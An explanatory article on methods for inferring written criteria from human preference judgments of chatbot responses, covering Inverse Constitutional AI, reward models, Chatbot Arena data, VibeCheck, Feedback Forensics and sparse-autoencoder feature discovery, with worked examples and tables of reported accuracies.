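# Inferring written criteria from human judgments and testing them by predicting new ones

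## What does it mean to infer someone's criteria from their judgments?

Inferring criteria from judgments means taking a record of which AI responses people preferred and finding a short list of written statements that would account for those preferences. People compare or rate the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually without explaining their choices. Researchers have built methods that propose criteria, often with the help of another language model, and then test them by predicting judgments that weren't used to find the criteria.

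Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a scenic bike tour. One response is a numbered list of legs, starting with Leggett to Fort Bragg and ending with Santa Barbara to Malibu, and it advises riding 40 to 60 miles a day for seven to ten days. A second response, invented for comparison, is three paragraphs of prose about the beauty of the Pacific coast that end by asking how far the user likes to ride. A rater, meaning a person who judges responses, picks the list. The rater may like lists. Or the stops and distances may have mattered, in which case the same facts in prose would have won too. The rater might also have wanted an answer and disliked getting a question back.

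Each of these guesses becomes a criterion when it is written as a rule: "prefer the response laid out as a list", "prefer the response with specific places and distances", or "prefer the response that answers without asking a question first". All three fit the choice, but they can predict different choices on a later pair. If that pair were a vague list and a precise paragraph, the first criterion would predict the list and the second would predict the paragraph.

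The itinerary is a real example, which Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *What's In My Human Feedback?* from a dataset in which some raters wrote down their reasons. The rater in this example wrote that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". Most recorded choices have no such note.

### Choices without reasons

A pairwise preference records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater chose. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) represents it as an instruction x, two responses y₀ and y₁, and a label z, which is 0 or 1 and marks the better response, but does not include the rater's reason.

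One reason to ask raters to compare two responses rather than mark each one is that a consistent marking scheme is hard to set across a large crowd, whereas anyone can say which of two answers is better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about the public website of the same name, where visitors put their own prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Later votes on the site support this reasoning, because people's standards changed while their comparisons held steady. Visitors can also vote for a tie or declare both answers bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) followed votes on models that had not changed. In fourteen pairings with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet across the unchanged models, the stronger model's share of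 votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

Developers use pairwise preferences to train reward models, which give any response a numerical score. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes such models trained at the AI company Anthropic. If two responses differ in score by d, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a chatbot to produce high-scoring responses.

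A good reward model predicts people's choices accurately but doesn't show the reasons for them. To test their reward models, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two responses by hand to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other was a fluent explanation with mistakes, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward models strongly preferred the fluent one, but it is impossible to tell from a single score whether the reason was its length, its confident tone, or its appearance of detail. The researchers suspect that the text was unlike anything in the training data, but this is also a guess made from outside the model.

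Rankings of chatbots lose still more information. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena had collected over 3 million votes by April 2025. Chiang and colleagues turn such votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry statistical model (1952), which assigns each chatbot m a coefficient ξₘ. The probability that chatbot m beats chatbot k is 1/(1 + e^(ξₖ − ξₘ)), the same curve as before, but with one number per chatbot instead of one per response. A win for a careful legal summary and a win for a good limerick both raise the coefficient, so readers of the leaderboard can't tell which kind of win contributed to it.

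Some projects ask for reasons. *DSArena* (2026), a platform for comparing AI-written data-science reports, collects voters' reasons along with their blind votes. But much existing preference data doesn't include reasons.

### From written principles to judgments, and back

Human verdicts are slow and expensive to gather, so researchers began asking language models for verdicts instead. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a typical prompt, in which the model is given a Reddit question and two answers and must output 1 or 2 to indicate which answer readers are more likely to upvote. In an early test, Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters 65% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 66% of the time. A language model that picks the better response without any inferred criteria is a default judge, and it is the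 natural baseline for an inferred list. If the default judge already predicts the raters' choices well, a list of criteria has little room to improve on it.

The Reddit prompt also contains a hint that people often upvote answers for being helpful, relevant or entertaining. This hint is a small set of criteria written in advance. Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, builds on the same idea. People first write a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model then uses those principles to compare responses, and its judgments become feedback for training a chatbot.

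In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) worked in the opposite direction. They start with existing judgments and look for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those judgments as possible. They treat this as lossy compression of many long pairs of texts into a few readable lines. In this setting, a constitution is a short list of criteria meant to account for a set of judgments, whether or not anyone ever wrote it down or followed it.

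"Infer" can be too strong a word here. A constitution can be read as a summary that predicts raters' choices or, more ambitiously, as a statement of their reasons. Findeis and colleagues claim only the first. Several constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and a criterion may predict people's choices even if none of them considered it. For example, if responses in list form also tend to be more specific, "prefer lists" will predict the choices of a rater who cares only about specificity.

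### Testing by prediction

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual procedure for pairs into three roles. A discoverer, typically a language model, reads one part of the data, including the choices, and proposes criteria. An annotator, also a language model, judges whether each criterion favours response A, response B or neither, taking one criterion and one pair at a time. An executor then combines the criteria that were kept into a single prediction for each new pair. The executor may be a simple vote, a fitted statistical model, or a language model that reads the whole constitution and predicts the choice directly.

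Suppose the constitution contains "prefer lists" and "prefer specific places and distances", and a new pair sets a vague list against a precise paragraph. The annotator records one vote for each response. The executor has to break the tie, although nothing in the two principles ranks one above the other. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of pairs on which the executor's prediction matches the rater's actual choice.

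The pairs in this last step must be held-out judgments, which were not used to find the criteria. Otherwise a discoverer could succeed by memorising. For example, "Prefer the response that mentions Fort Bragg" fits the bike-tour choice perfectly but is useless for nearly every other choice. A constitution with one such criterion per pair could reproduce all the judgments it was built from without being able to predict new ones.

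Selecting from many candidate criteria can turn up some that match the rater only by luck. A worthless criterion that favours one response or the other at random has a 9/256 chance, about 3.5%, of matching the rater on at least seven of eight pairs. In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidates. If all 400 were worthless, about 14 would still be expected to match that well. Testing them on new pairs would help identify them, because their expected accuracy there is only a half.

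For this reason Findeis and colleagues, in their main test on human judgments, drew 65 pairs for finding criteria and a separate 65 for testing them, and repeated this with six random seeds. They did not split the data for two individual users, who had made only 9 and 12 choices. The scores for those users therefore show how well a constitution fits the choices it was derived from, which is a weaker result than predicting new ones.

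The chance baseline for pairs is 50%, because random guessing between two responses is right half the time. For this baseline to be fair, researchers have to leave out ties or treat them separately. They also have to balance the order of the responses. If the chosen response came first in 60% of the pairs, always picking the first would score 60%. Movva and colleagues swap the two responses at random, and Clifford and colleagues include each pair in both orders. A choice among four responses has a baseline of 25%, unless researchers first split it into pairs.

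Chance can also strongly affect scores on small tests. Random guessing on 65 pairs will score between about 38% and 62% roughly 95% of the time. A single result of 58% on a test of that size is therefore weak evidence that a constitution has captured anything about the person's judgments.

### Coverage and criterion accuracy

Reconstruction accuracy measures how well the whole arrangement works. Clifford and colleagues use two simpler measures to describe each criterion separately. Coverage is the share of cases to which the criterion applies. Criterion accuracy is the share of those cases in which it favours the response the rater chose. Here is an invented example for "prefer the response laid out as a list", which does not apply when both responses are lists or neither is.

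| Pair | Rater chose | Criterion favours | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | yes |
| 2 | B | B | yes |
| 3 | A | neither | does not apply |
| 4 | B | B | yes |
| 5 | A | B | no |
| 6 | B | neither | does not apply |
| 7 | A | A | yes |
| 8 | B | B | yes |

The criterion applies to 6 of the 8 pairs, so its coverage is 75%. It favours the chosen response in 5 of those 6, so its accuracy is 83%. Using it alone, and tossing a coin for the other two pairs, would predict 6 of the 8 choices correctly on average. In general, the expected score for a single criterion used this way is 50% + coverage × (accuracy − 50%).

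A less accurate criterion can be the more useful predictor if its coverage is higher. Findeis and colleagues tested criteria on 7,490 pairs from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversies. A criterion favouring numbered lists had an accuracy of 71.6% but a coverage of only 17.7%, while one favouring overly long responses had an accuracy of 57.7% and a coverage of 96.9%. By the formula above, the list criterion would predict about 54% of judgments correctly on its own, and the length criterion about 57%.

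### Who judged what

Much of the research draws on the same five datasets, and the judgments in them differ in kind.

Chatbot Arena records anonymous volunteers' votes on answers to their own prompts. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, with 77% of the conversations in English. AlpacaEval, from the group behind AlpacaFarm, is more controlled and has only 648 pairs of model outputs, each judged by four raters. Findeis and colleagues try to predict the majority verdict, which hides disagreement between individual raters.

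For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about subjects the participants considered important or controversial. Participants rated each of up to four responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the slider's position became a score from 1 to 100. Because they did not choose between pairs of responses, researchers who want pairwise preferences must derive them from the scores. Movva and colleagues, for instance, compare the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and treat the other combinations as ties.

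Bai and colleagues gathered the HH-RLHF dataset from paid crowdworkers, who chose between two responses at each step of a conversation. In one part, workers picked the more helpful and honest response, largely by their own idea of what "helpful" means. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Findeis and colleagues describe the less harmful response as the selected one, so anyone inferring criteria has to check which response the labels mark as preferred. Reading the labels backwards would produce a constitution that favours harm. The data also came mostly from a small group of workers, with roughly 20 people accounting for about 80% of it when Bai's team vetted its most prolific workers.

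*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, the dataset that the bike tour comes from. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, a rater picked the best of four responses. Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to make the responses differ in the values they express, because a rater's choice can't reveal a preference about anything the responses share. Raters also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons, so researchers can compare inferred criteria with the raters' own explanations.

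## How does a language model turn choices into a list of criteria?

Few raters explain their choices as the bike-tour rater did, so *Inverse Constitutional AI* gives a language model one pair and the rater's choice, and has it guess the reason. A guess based on one pair is often wrong, so most of the method checks which guesses also fit the other pairs.

### The goal

Findeis and colleagues write the task as an optimisation problem. Let o stand for the raters' original choices on a set of pairs. Let M(c) stand for the choices that a language model M makes on the same pairs when its prompt contains the constitution c. The task is then to

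maximise agreement(o, M(c)) over all constitutions c with at most n criteria,

where agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices coincide. In most of the experiments n is 5. The formula refers to a particular model, M, so a constitution that works well for one model may work badly for another, and in the experiments this does happen.

In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, Findeis (2026) calls inferring written criteria from choices a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher observes behaviour and works out what reward it would maximise. Here the behaviour is a set of choices, and the answer has to be a few English sentences instead of a numerical function.

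Nobody can search every possible list of English sentences, so the algorithm only approximates the goal. It collects many candidate criteria, scores each one separately, and keeps the few with the best scores.

### One criterion, five steps

The steps are easiest to follow on data where the right answer is known. Findeis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo write pairs of very short stories about a person and a pet. In one pair, Tom's cat knocks a stack of plates off the refrigerator during hide and seek in one story, and Dave's dog drags him across a park after a squirrel in the other. The researchers always marked the cat story as preferred. They combined ten such pairs with ten about T-shirt colours and ten about ice cream. One run of the algorithm produced a constitution that included "Select the response that features a cat instead of a dog."

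In the first step, generation, the discoverer receives the two stories and the rater's choice, and proposes several rules of ten words or fewer. It does this twice for each pair, with different prompts. In one prompt, the researchers ask why the rater chose as they did. In the other, they tell the model that the rater was looking for bad responses, and ask for rules that pick out a bad trait. They added the second prompt because a single prompt seldom produced rules of both kinds. The Tom and Dave pair could yield the cat rule, a rule about funny pets, and perhaps a rule favouring broken crockery.

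The next step is clustering, because ten cat stories will lead to the cat rule many times in slightly different words. An embedding model converts each candidate into a list of numbers, with similar sentences getting similar numbers. A standard procedure, k-means, then uses these numbers to sort the candidates into k groups. The rule "features a cat as the pet", which came from another run, would probably fall into the same group as the cat rule in this example.

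In the third step, subsampling, the algorithm draws one candidate at random from each group and discards the others. The cat rule was one of the candidates drawn.

The fourth step is testing. The annotator is given each of the 30 pairs and a batch of criteria, but not the rater's choice, and answers "A", "B" or "None" for every criterion. For the cat rule, if it makes no mistakes, it will pick the cat story in the ten pet pairs and answer "None" for the other 20. That gives the rule ten correct votes and no incorrect ones.

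In the last step, the algorithm filters out any criterion that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs or does not help to predict the choices. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n. The cat rule passes easily, with coverage of 33% and a score of +10. A rule in favour of cats called Mr. Whiskers might apply to only one pair in 30, and the coverage threshold would remove it. In the actual run, the cat rule ranked second, behind a criterion about lemon ice cream.

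Ranking by net votes rewards coverage as well as accuracy, so on PRISM the criterion about overly long responses would rank above the one about numbered lists. But the ranking doesn't account for overlap. If two criteria match the judgments on the same pairs, both can make the list, even though the second adds almost nothing. One constitution from the AlpacaEval data lists "includes redundant information" first and "is overly verbose and repetitive" second. An optional final round of clustering is meant to catch such duplicates.

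Here, a language model makes the choices, with instructions to follow the finished list of rules where they apply and to choose at random otherwise.

### Planted rules

The pet stories belong to the first of three synthetic datasets, each with 30 pairs and three planted rules. The researchers intended the first dataset's rules, about pets, colours and ice cream, to be orthogonal to the model's own preferences, so that it would have no strong leaning either way. The second dataset favours truthful, helpful and polite answers, as the model does by default. The third has the same pairs as the second, with every label reversed. These runs used GPT-3.5-Turbo for every step, and the table gives the average agreement over six of them.

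| Planted rules | Default judge | With constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, colours and ice cream | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite | 100% | 92% |
| The same, with labels reversed | 0% | 84% |

The constitutions carry information about the labels, since the same model goes from 0% to 84% on the reversed set when it uses them. But Findeis and colleagues tested them on the 30 pairs that had produced them, so the figures measure how well the constitutions fit those pairs, not how well they predict new judgments. In the middle row, the default judge was already right about every pair, and giving it five rules made it less accurate.

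The recovered criteria are often close to the planted ones, though not always in the expected form. The weakest constitution for the first dataset (73%) has "suggests a tangy treat for refreshment" in place of the planted rule about lemon, and "stability and confidence in clothing choice" in place of the rule about colour. GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to describe lemon ice cream and blue shirts in these terms.

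The paper describes the planted rule as favouring green over blue, but the best constitution contains two criteria that favour blue. If the labels had favoured green, an executor following those two criteria would have got all ten shirt pairs wrong and scored at most 20 out of 30. The executor scored 29, so the labels almost certainly favoured blue, which would mean that the paper describes its data incorrectly and that the algorithm found the rule actually used.

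Findeis and colleagues also varied the number of criteria on this dataset. Agreement was 52% with one criterion, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. One perfect criterion covering a third of the pairs, with random guesses on the rest, would average 67%, so 52% is lower than expected. This may be because a language model told to choose at random doesn't really do so, and on these pairs its default choices were wrong more often than right.

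### Human choices, and the same choices reversed

The researchers took human judgments from AlpacaEval, using 65 pairs to find criteria and another 65 to test them. The default judge already agrees with most of these judgments, so they also ran the experiment with every label reversed. GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, wrote all the constitutions, and both models then used them to judge pairs. A larger run on the reversed labels used all 648 pairs, split into two sets of 324.

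| Labels | Held-out pairs | Executor | Default judge | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| Original | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65% | 67% |
| Reversed | 65 | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| Reversed | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% |
| Reversed | 324 | GPT-4o | 34% | 61% |
| Reversed | 324 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46% | 54% |

On the original labels, the constitution did not improve GPT-4o's predictions and may have made them slightly worse. Findeis and colleagues expected little gain on these labels, and they present the result as matching the default judge while adding a list that people can read and edit. The reversed labels leave much more room for improvement, and GPT-4o gained 39 points on them in the small test and 28 in the large one. The small test was unstable, with individual runs ranging from 54% to 72%.

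Picking whichever response the default judge rejects scores 72% on the small reversed set, compared with 66% for GPT-4o with the constitution. A constitution could therefore do well just by conveying that the worse response should win. Some of the recovered criteria come close to conveying just that, such as "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic". Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few such criteria may put the model into an "opposite persona" that reverses its choices even on pairs the criteria don't cover. The experiment shows that written criteria can override a model's default choices, but it is weaker evidence that the individual criteria capture anything specific.

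Two other baselines help show where the gain comes from. One, adapted from PopAlign, has the model write its own principles for each pair before choosing, without seeing any of the raters' choices. With GPT-4o it scored 69% on the original labels, about the same as the constitution, but only 30% on the reversed ones. Writing down principles is therefore not enough, and the improvement has to come from the choices in the training data. The other baseline is PairRM, a small reward model trained further on the same few pairs. It reached 38% on the small reversed set and 50% on the large one, so with this little data, written criteria conveyed an unusual preference better than further training of the reward model did.

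GPT-3.5-Turbo could not make much use of the constitutions that GPT-4o had written. It scored 39% on the reversed labels, which the paper describes as no better than chance. That score is below chance, and the model was still mostly making its default choices. In the larger test it scored slightly above 50%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku did better, scoring 59% and 60% with the best constitution from the small run, compared with 70% for GPT-4o with the same constitution. A low score can therefore mean that the model making the predictions failed to apply a good constitution.

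The newest of these models is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Current models follow instructions much better, so the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo is better read as a sign that the executor matters than as a measure of how much it matters today. Findeis and colleagues estimate that repeating the main experiments, without the larger test or the ablations, would cost about $52 in model fees.

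The same team tried the method on HH-RLHF, using 100 pairs to find criteria and 1,000 to test them. Constitutions from the harmlessness data all included a rule against promoting illegal acts. They beat the default judge on harmlessness but not on helpfulness, while those from the helpfulness data beat it only on helpfulness. In smaller trials on single users and demographic groups, constitutions also fitted the data they came from best.

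### Which steps matter

An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much worse the result becomes. Findeis and colleagues ran ablations on the three synthetic datasets and the reversed AlpacaEval labels, with six runs for each table cell below.

| Version | Pets, colours, ice cream | Truthful, helpful, polite | The same, reversed | AlpacaEval, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87% | 92% | 84% | 66% |
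| One neutral prompt, one criterion per pair | 82% | 89% | 63% | 66% |
| Five pairs per prompt | 83% | 98% | 69% | 72% |
| No removal of duplicates | 80% | 94% | 84% | 70% |
| No testing or filtering | 52% | 69% | 31% | 41% |

Removing the testing and filtering steps hurts performance by far the most. Without them, the algorithm fills the constitution with rules drawn at random from the clusters, and it does worse than chance on the reversed labels. This is probably because one of the two prompts always assumes that the rater wanted the bad response, so on ordinary data it produces many rules that favor the wrong response. The method relies on testing against the other pairs to identify those rules.

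The other changes have mixed effects. Using a single neutral prompt lowers the score by 21 points on the reversed synthetic labels, where the right rules describe bad traits, but hardly at all on AlpacaEval. Keeping duplicates lowers the score for pets, colours and ice cream and raises it for AlpacaEval. (The paper's discussion of duplicates swaps two of the synthetic datasets relative to its table.) Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. When duplicates are kept, for example, the standard deviation on the first dataset is 17 points.

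In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) looked more closely at the algorithm's early steps and found that it proposed many criteria that made sense only for the pair they came from. One favoured the response that "engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. The coverage threshold should eventually remove a criterion like this. But by then it may have been randomly chosen to represent its cluster, in which case the more general criteria in that cluster are already gone, and later steps can only discard criteria, not repair them.

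The first fix asks for more general rules and keeps the criterion closest to the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. The second groups pairs by the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, then asks for one rule that explains three similar pairs. Where the two responses had clearly different quality ratings, accuracy on 500 held-out pairs rose from 71.2% to 73.8% with the first fix and to 76.2% with the second. On ordinary HH-RLHF harmlessness data, the original method and both fixes scored between 60.5% and 60.8%, while a constitution of irrelevant rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6%. Better candidate rules seem to help only when the choices already have a visible pattern.

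In ICAI+, Clifford and colleagues' refined version of the ICAI algorithm, a model rewrites a weak criterion after seeing pairs on which the criterion failed and pairs on which it succeeded.

### Searching 13,000 choices for biases

A list of five criteria leaves out most of what the algorithm finds, so Findeis and colleagues stopped before the filtering step to look for unwanted patterns in preference data. They generated and tested 400 candidates on 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. They picked by hand those that looked like biases and tested them on 13,253 pairs from three datasets. They used GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, for all the annotation. Each cell below gives criterion accuracy, then coverage.

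| "Select the response that…" | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% / 80% | 57% / 97% | 58% / 97% |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% / 12% | 62% / 46% | 72% / 18% |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 59% / 11% | 57% / 11% | 49% / 31% |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50% / 2% | 41% / 10% | 58% / 46% |
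| is overly general and vague | 30% / 16% | 27% / 10% | 26% / 23% |

An accuracy far below 50% is as informative as one far above it, because it means raters usually chose the response that fit the criterion less. When one response was vaguer than the other, raters in all three datasets chose the less vague one about 70% to 74% of the time. PRISM participants, who often discussed controversial subjects, chose the more neutral response more often than not, while Chatbot Arena visitors usually chose the less neutral one.

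Low coverage can make an accuracy figure meaningless. A criterion favouring ambiguous or non-committal language was 100% accurate on AlpacaEval, but it applied to only one of the 648 pairs. The 50% accuracy for neutrality on AlpacaEval is based on about 14 pairs.

The search also casts some doubt on the constitutions from the smaller experiments, because it suggests that a criterion can appear in one without describing the raters' preferences. In three of the six runs on the original AlpacaEval labels, the constitution contained a criterion in favour of verbose or redundant responses, and in the most accurate run, "Includes redundant information" came first. Yet in the bias search, a nearly identical criterion applied to only 7% of AlpacaEval pairs and matched the recorded choice in 45% of those. The earlier criterion could have done well on 65 pairs by luck. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may also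 classify different responses as redundant, in which case the same sentence was in effect two different criteria.

### Where else criteria can come from

Researchers have changed nearly every part of this procedure, including its order. Kostolansky (2024), in an MIT master's thesis also called *Inverse Constitutional AI*, clustered the pairs before writing any criteria. He worked on the problem at the same time as Findeis and colleagues. He embedded 5,000 pairs from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, sorted them into as many as 20 clusters, and had GPT-4 Turbo read ten pairs from each cluster and state the principle behind the choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo then applied each principle to 30 other pairs from the same cluster.

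Average accuracy ranged from 51.7% to 68.3%, depending on the settings. The best single cluster reached 83.3%, but that could be due to chance. It came from a run with ten clusters and an average of 67%. Even if every principle in that run had a true accuracy of 67%, at least one would score 83% or more about a third of the time.

The clusters grouped pairs by topic, regardless of why the rater had preferred one response. Kostolansky confirmed this with 10,000 pairs that a model had relabelled according to one of two known principles. Nearly every cluster was split about evenly between the two. In his thesis, he concludes that the clustering approach failed and suggests writing a principle for each pair first and then clustering the principles, which is the order Findeis and colleagues chose.

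Another weakness is that the discoverer guesses from one quick reading of each pair. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) have a language model play several personas, who debate each choice and offer competing rationales for it. The criteria come from the whole debate. The executor can be a language model or a decision tree, which checks criteria one at a time and can use each answer to determine which comes next. On two sets of judgments about creative writing and similar tasks, the method predicted preferences better on average than the principle-based methods they compared it with. Language models also preferred its constitutions, but that is weak evidence that human raters would. A debate can supply reasons that a single reading would miss, but they are still the model's guesses about what people might have thought.

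Asking people for their reasons avoids that problem, and *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that builds its principles from those reasons. But when participants rated individual principles from this method and from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, they showed no significant preference for either, and the ratings differed significantly on only one of seven qualities. A guessed principle can apparently look as good as one based on a reason someone gave, so a criterion's appeal is a poor guide to its origin.

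### Traits that tell models apart

One can first ask how two responses differ, and only later consider why a rater preferred one of them. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looks for traits that distinguish the outputs of two particular chatbots. It calls such a trait a vibe and defines it as a scale with two ends, such as formal to friendly.

GPT-4o reads small batches of paired responses from two chatbots and proposes traits on which the chatbots differ, each expressed as a scale. Two other language models then score every pair on each scale, giving 1 if chatbot A's response is closer to the high end, −1 if B's is, and 0 if there's no difference. They judge each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0. A trait must pass two tests to stay on the list. First, the two judges' scores must have a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.2, where 0 is chance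 agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Second, the average score over all pairs must differ from zero by at least 0.05, which means that one chatbot shows the trait somewhat more consistently than the other. GPT-4o then proposes new traits based on the pairs where the surviving ones failed to identify which chatbot wrote which response.

Dunlap and colleagues use human preferences only after both tests, when they fit two logistic regressions to the trait scores. A logistic regression gives each trait a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. On held-out pairs from Chatbot Arena, one regression was 80% accurate at identifying which chatbot wrote which response, and the other was 61% accurate at predicting which response the human voter preferred.

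Llama 3's responses were easy to recognise because they were funnier and used more bold type than GPT-4's, but the gap between the two figures suggests that much of what makes a chatbot recognisable matters little to voters. A trait can also predict votes without being the one voters care about. If people prefer Llama 3's responses for some other reason, every habit peculiar to Llama 3 will help to predict their votes.

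*VibeCheck* also misses some differences because of the model it uses to find them, GPT-4o. Dunlap and colleagues compared its findings with a list of differences between human and ChatGPT answers that 200 people had helped compile. The system found most of the items, including ChatGPT's formal tone and longer answers, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o is bad at detecting faults it shares.

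### A fixed list and a single score

Automatic discovery makes datasets hard to compare, because each one yields its own set of criteria with its own wording. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) instead test the same list of traits on every dataset. They compiled the list by hand from research on model quirks, online discussions, and the output of *Inverse Constitutional AI* and *VibeCheck*. A language model decides which response in each pair shows a trait more, and the toolkit compares the model's answers with the human choices.

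The comparison gives one number per trait, called strength, which is Cohen's kappa multiplied by coverage. Kappa is (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The toolkit shuffles the order of the responses, so chance agreement is 0.5, and the formula becomes

strength = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5) × coverage.

Strength runs from −1 to 1. A trait that raters always favour and that applies to every pair scores 1, and a trait that makes no difference scores 0. Strength equals correct votes minus incorrect votes, divided by the number of pairs, so it is another form of the ranking in the filtering step of *Inverse Constitutional AI*. A criterion with strength s, used alone, should predict a fraction 0.5 + s/2 of the choices.

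On 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, the strongest traits were structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11). Conciseness scored −0.09. Even the strongest trait would therefore predict only about 58% or 59% of the votes on its own. The earlier bias search used a different annotator and a different sample from the same site, and its figures for overly long responses imply a strength of 0.14. Both measurements therefore show that Chatbot Arena voters favour longer responses, and by roughly the same amount.

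Such averages can hide opposite preferences. When people asked for help with professional emails, conciseness had a strength of 0.10 and verbosity −0.03. For songwriting, conciseness had a strength of −0.12 and verbosity 0.20. In a constitution for the whole dataset, the criterion "prefer the longer response" would be right more often than wrong, but it would work poorly for emails.

The fixed list also lets researchers compare kinds of raters. In the MultiPref dataset, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same 10,000 pairs. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgments, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert judgments, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For formatting and formal language, the strengths were also lowest for experts and highest for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model may follow simpler rules than people do, so a short list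 of simple traits can describe its judgments more completely.

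## Can criteria be found without asking a model to guess the reasons?

Every list of criteria so far has depended on a person or a language model to think of the reasons or traits on it, so it can't include a difference that neither thinks of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues first use a statistical procedure to find differences that recur across many pairs of responses. A language model then describes each difference without seeing which response the rater chose, and a regression tests which differences predict the choices.

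### Turning a pair into a few differences

The procedure works on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that *Inverse Constitutional AI* also uses to group similar criteria. The OpenAI model that Movva and colleagues use outputs 1,536 numbers per text. Together, these numbers carry a lot of information about topic and style, but a single number rarely has a meaning a person could name.

Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's leaves a record of how the two differ. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, and the prose answer about the bike tour got (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) while the list got (0.2, 0.4, 0.5). The difference is (0.6, −0.3, 0). The third number cancels because the responses share whatever it captures, such as the subject of cycling in California.

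A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses such a difference as a few features. Each feature has a direction d, which is a list of numbers as long as the embedding, and a value z for each pair. With 32 features, the network tries to rebuild the difference between the embeddings of responses A and B as a sum:

e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂.

In the invented example, a feature with direction (1, −0.5, 0) and value 0.6 reproduces the difference exactly. If the same direction fits many other pairs in which A is prose and B is a list, it is in effect a feature for prose. Swapping the two responses would change the value to −0.6, so the sign shows which response has more of the trait.

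Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing the values, to make the rebuilt differences as accurate as possible. The network is called sparse because it can keep only about four nonzero values per pair. This limit favors directions that capture differences found in many pairs. Movva and colleagues also require the first eight features to rebuild the differences reasonably well on their own, which encourages a mixture of broad and specific features.

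The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each of seven datasets and used 32 features every time. That number was a judgment call, not a count of the things people care about. On Community Alignment, 32 features included 24 distinct ones, and 128 features included 72. The extra features did not improve predictions on average across the datasets, so the researchers kept the shorter list, which had less repetition.

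### Putting a feature into words

A feature is a direction made of 1,536 numbers, so it must be described in words before it can serve as a criterion. GPT-5 reads five pairs with values in the top 5% for that feature and writes a short phrase for what sets response A apart from response B. It repeats this with different pairs until there are five candidate phrases. The phrases are still a language model's guesses about how texts differ, but anyone can check them against other texts, which is much easier than checking a guess about why a stranger preferred one text.

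The check uses 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active. For each phrase, the annotator, GPT-5-mini, labels each pair +1 if the phrase fits response A better, −1 if it fits B better, and 0 if it fits neither. The researchers keep the phrase whose labels correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature from later analyses if that correlation is not statistically significant.

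This test is fairly easy to pass. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The average correlation was 0.33, so the annotator's answers accounted for about 11% of the variation in a typical feature's values. They could not have accounted for all of it, because the annotator has only three possible answers while the feature values vary continuously.

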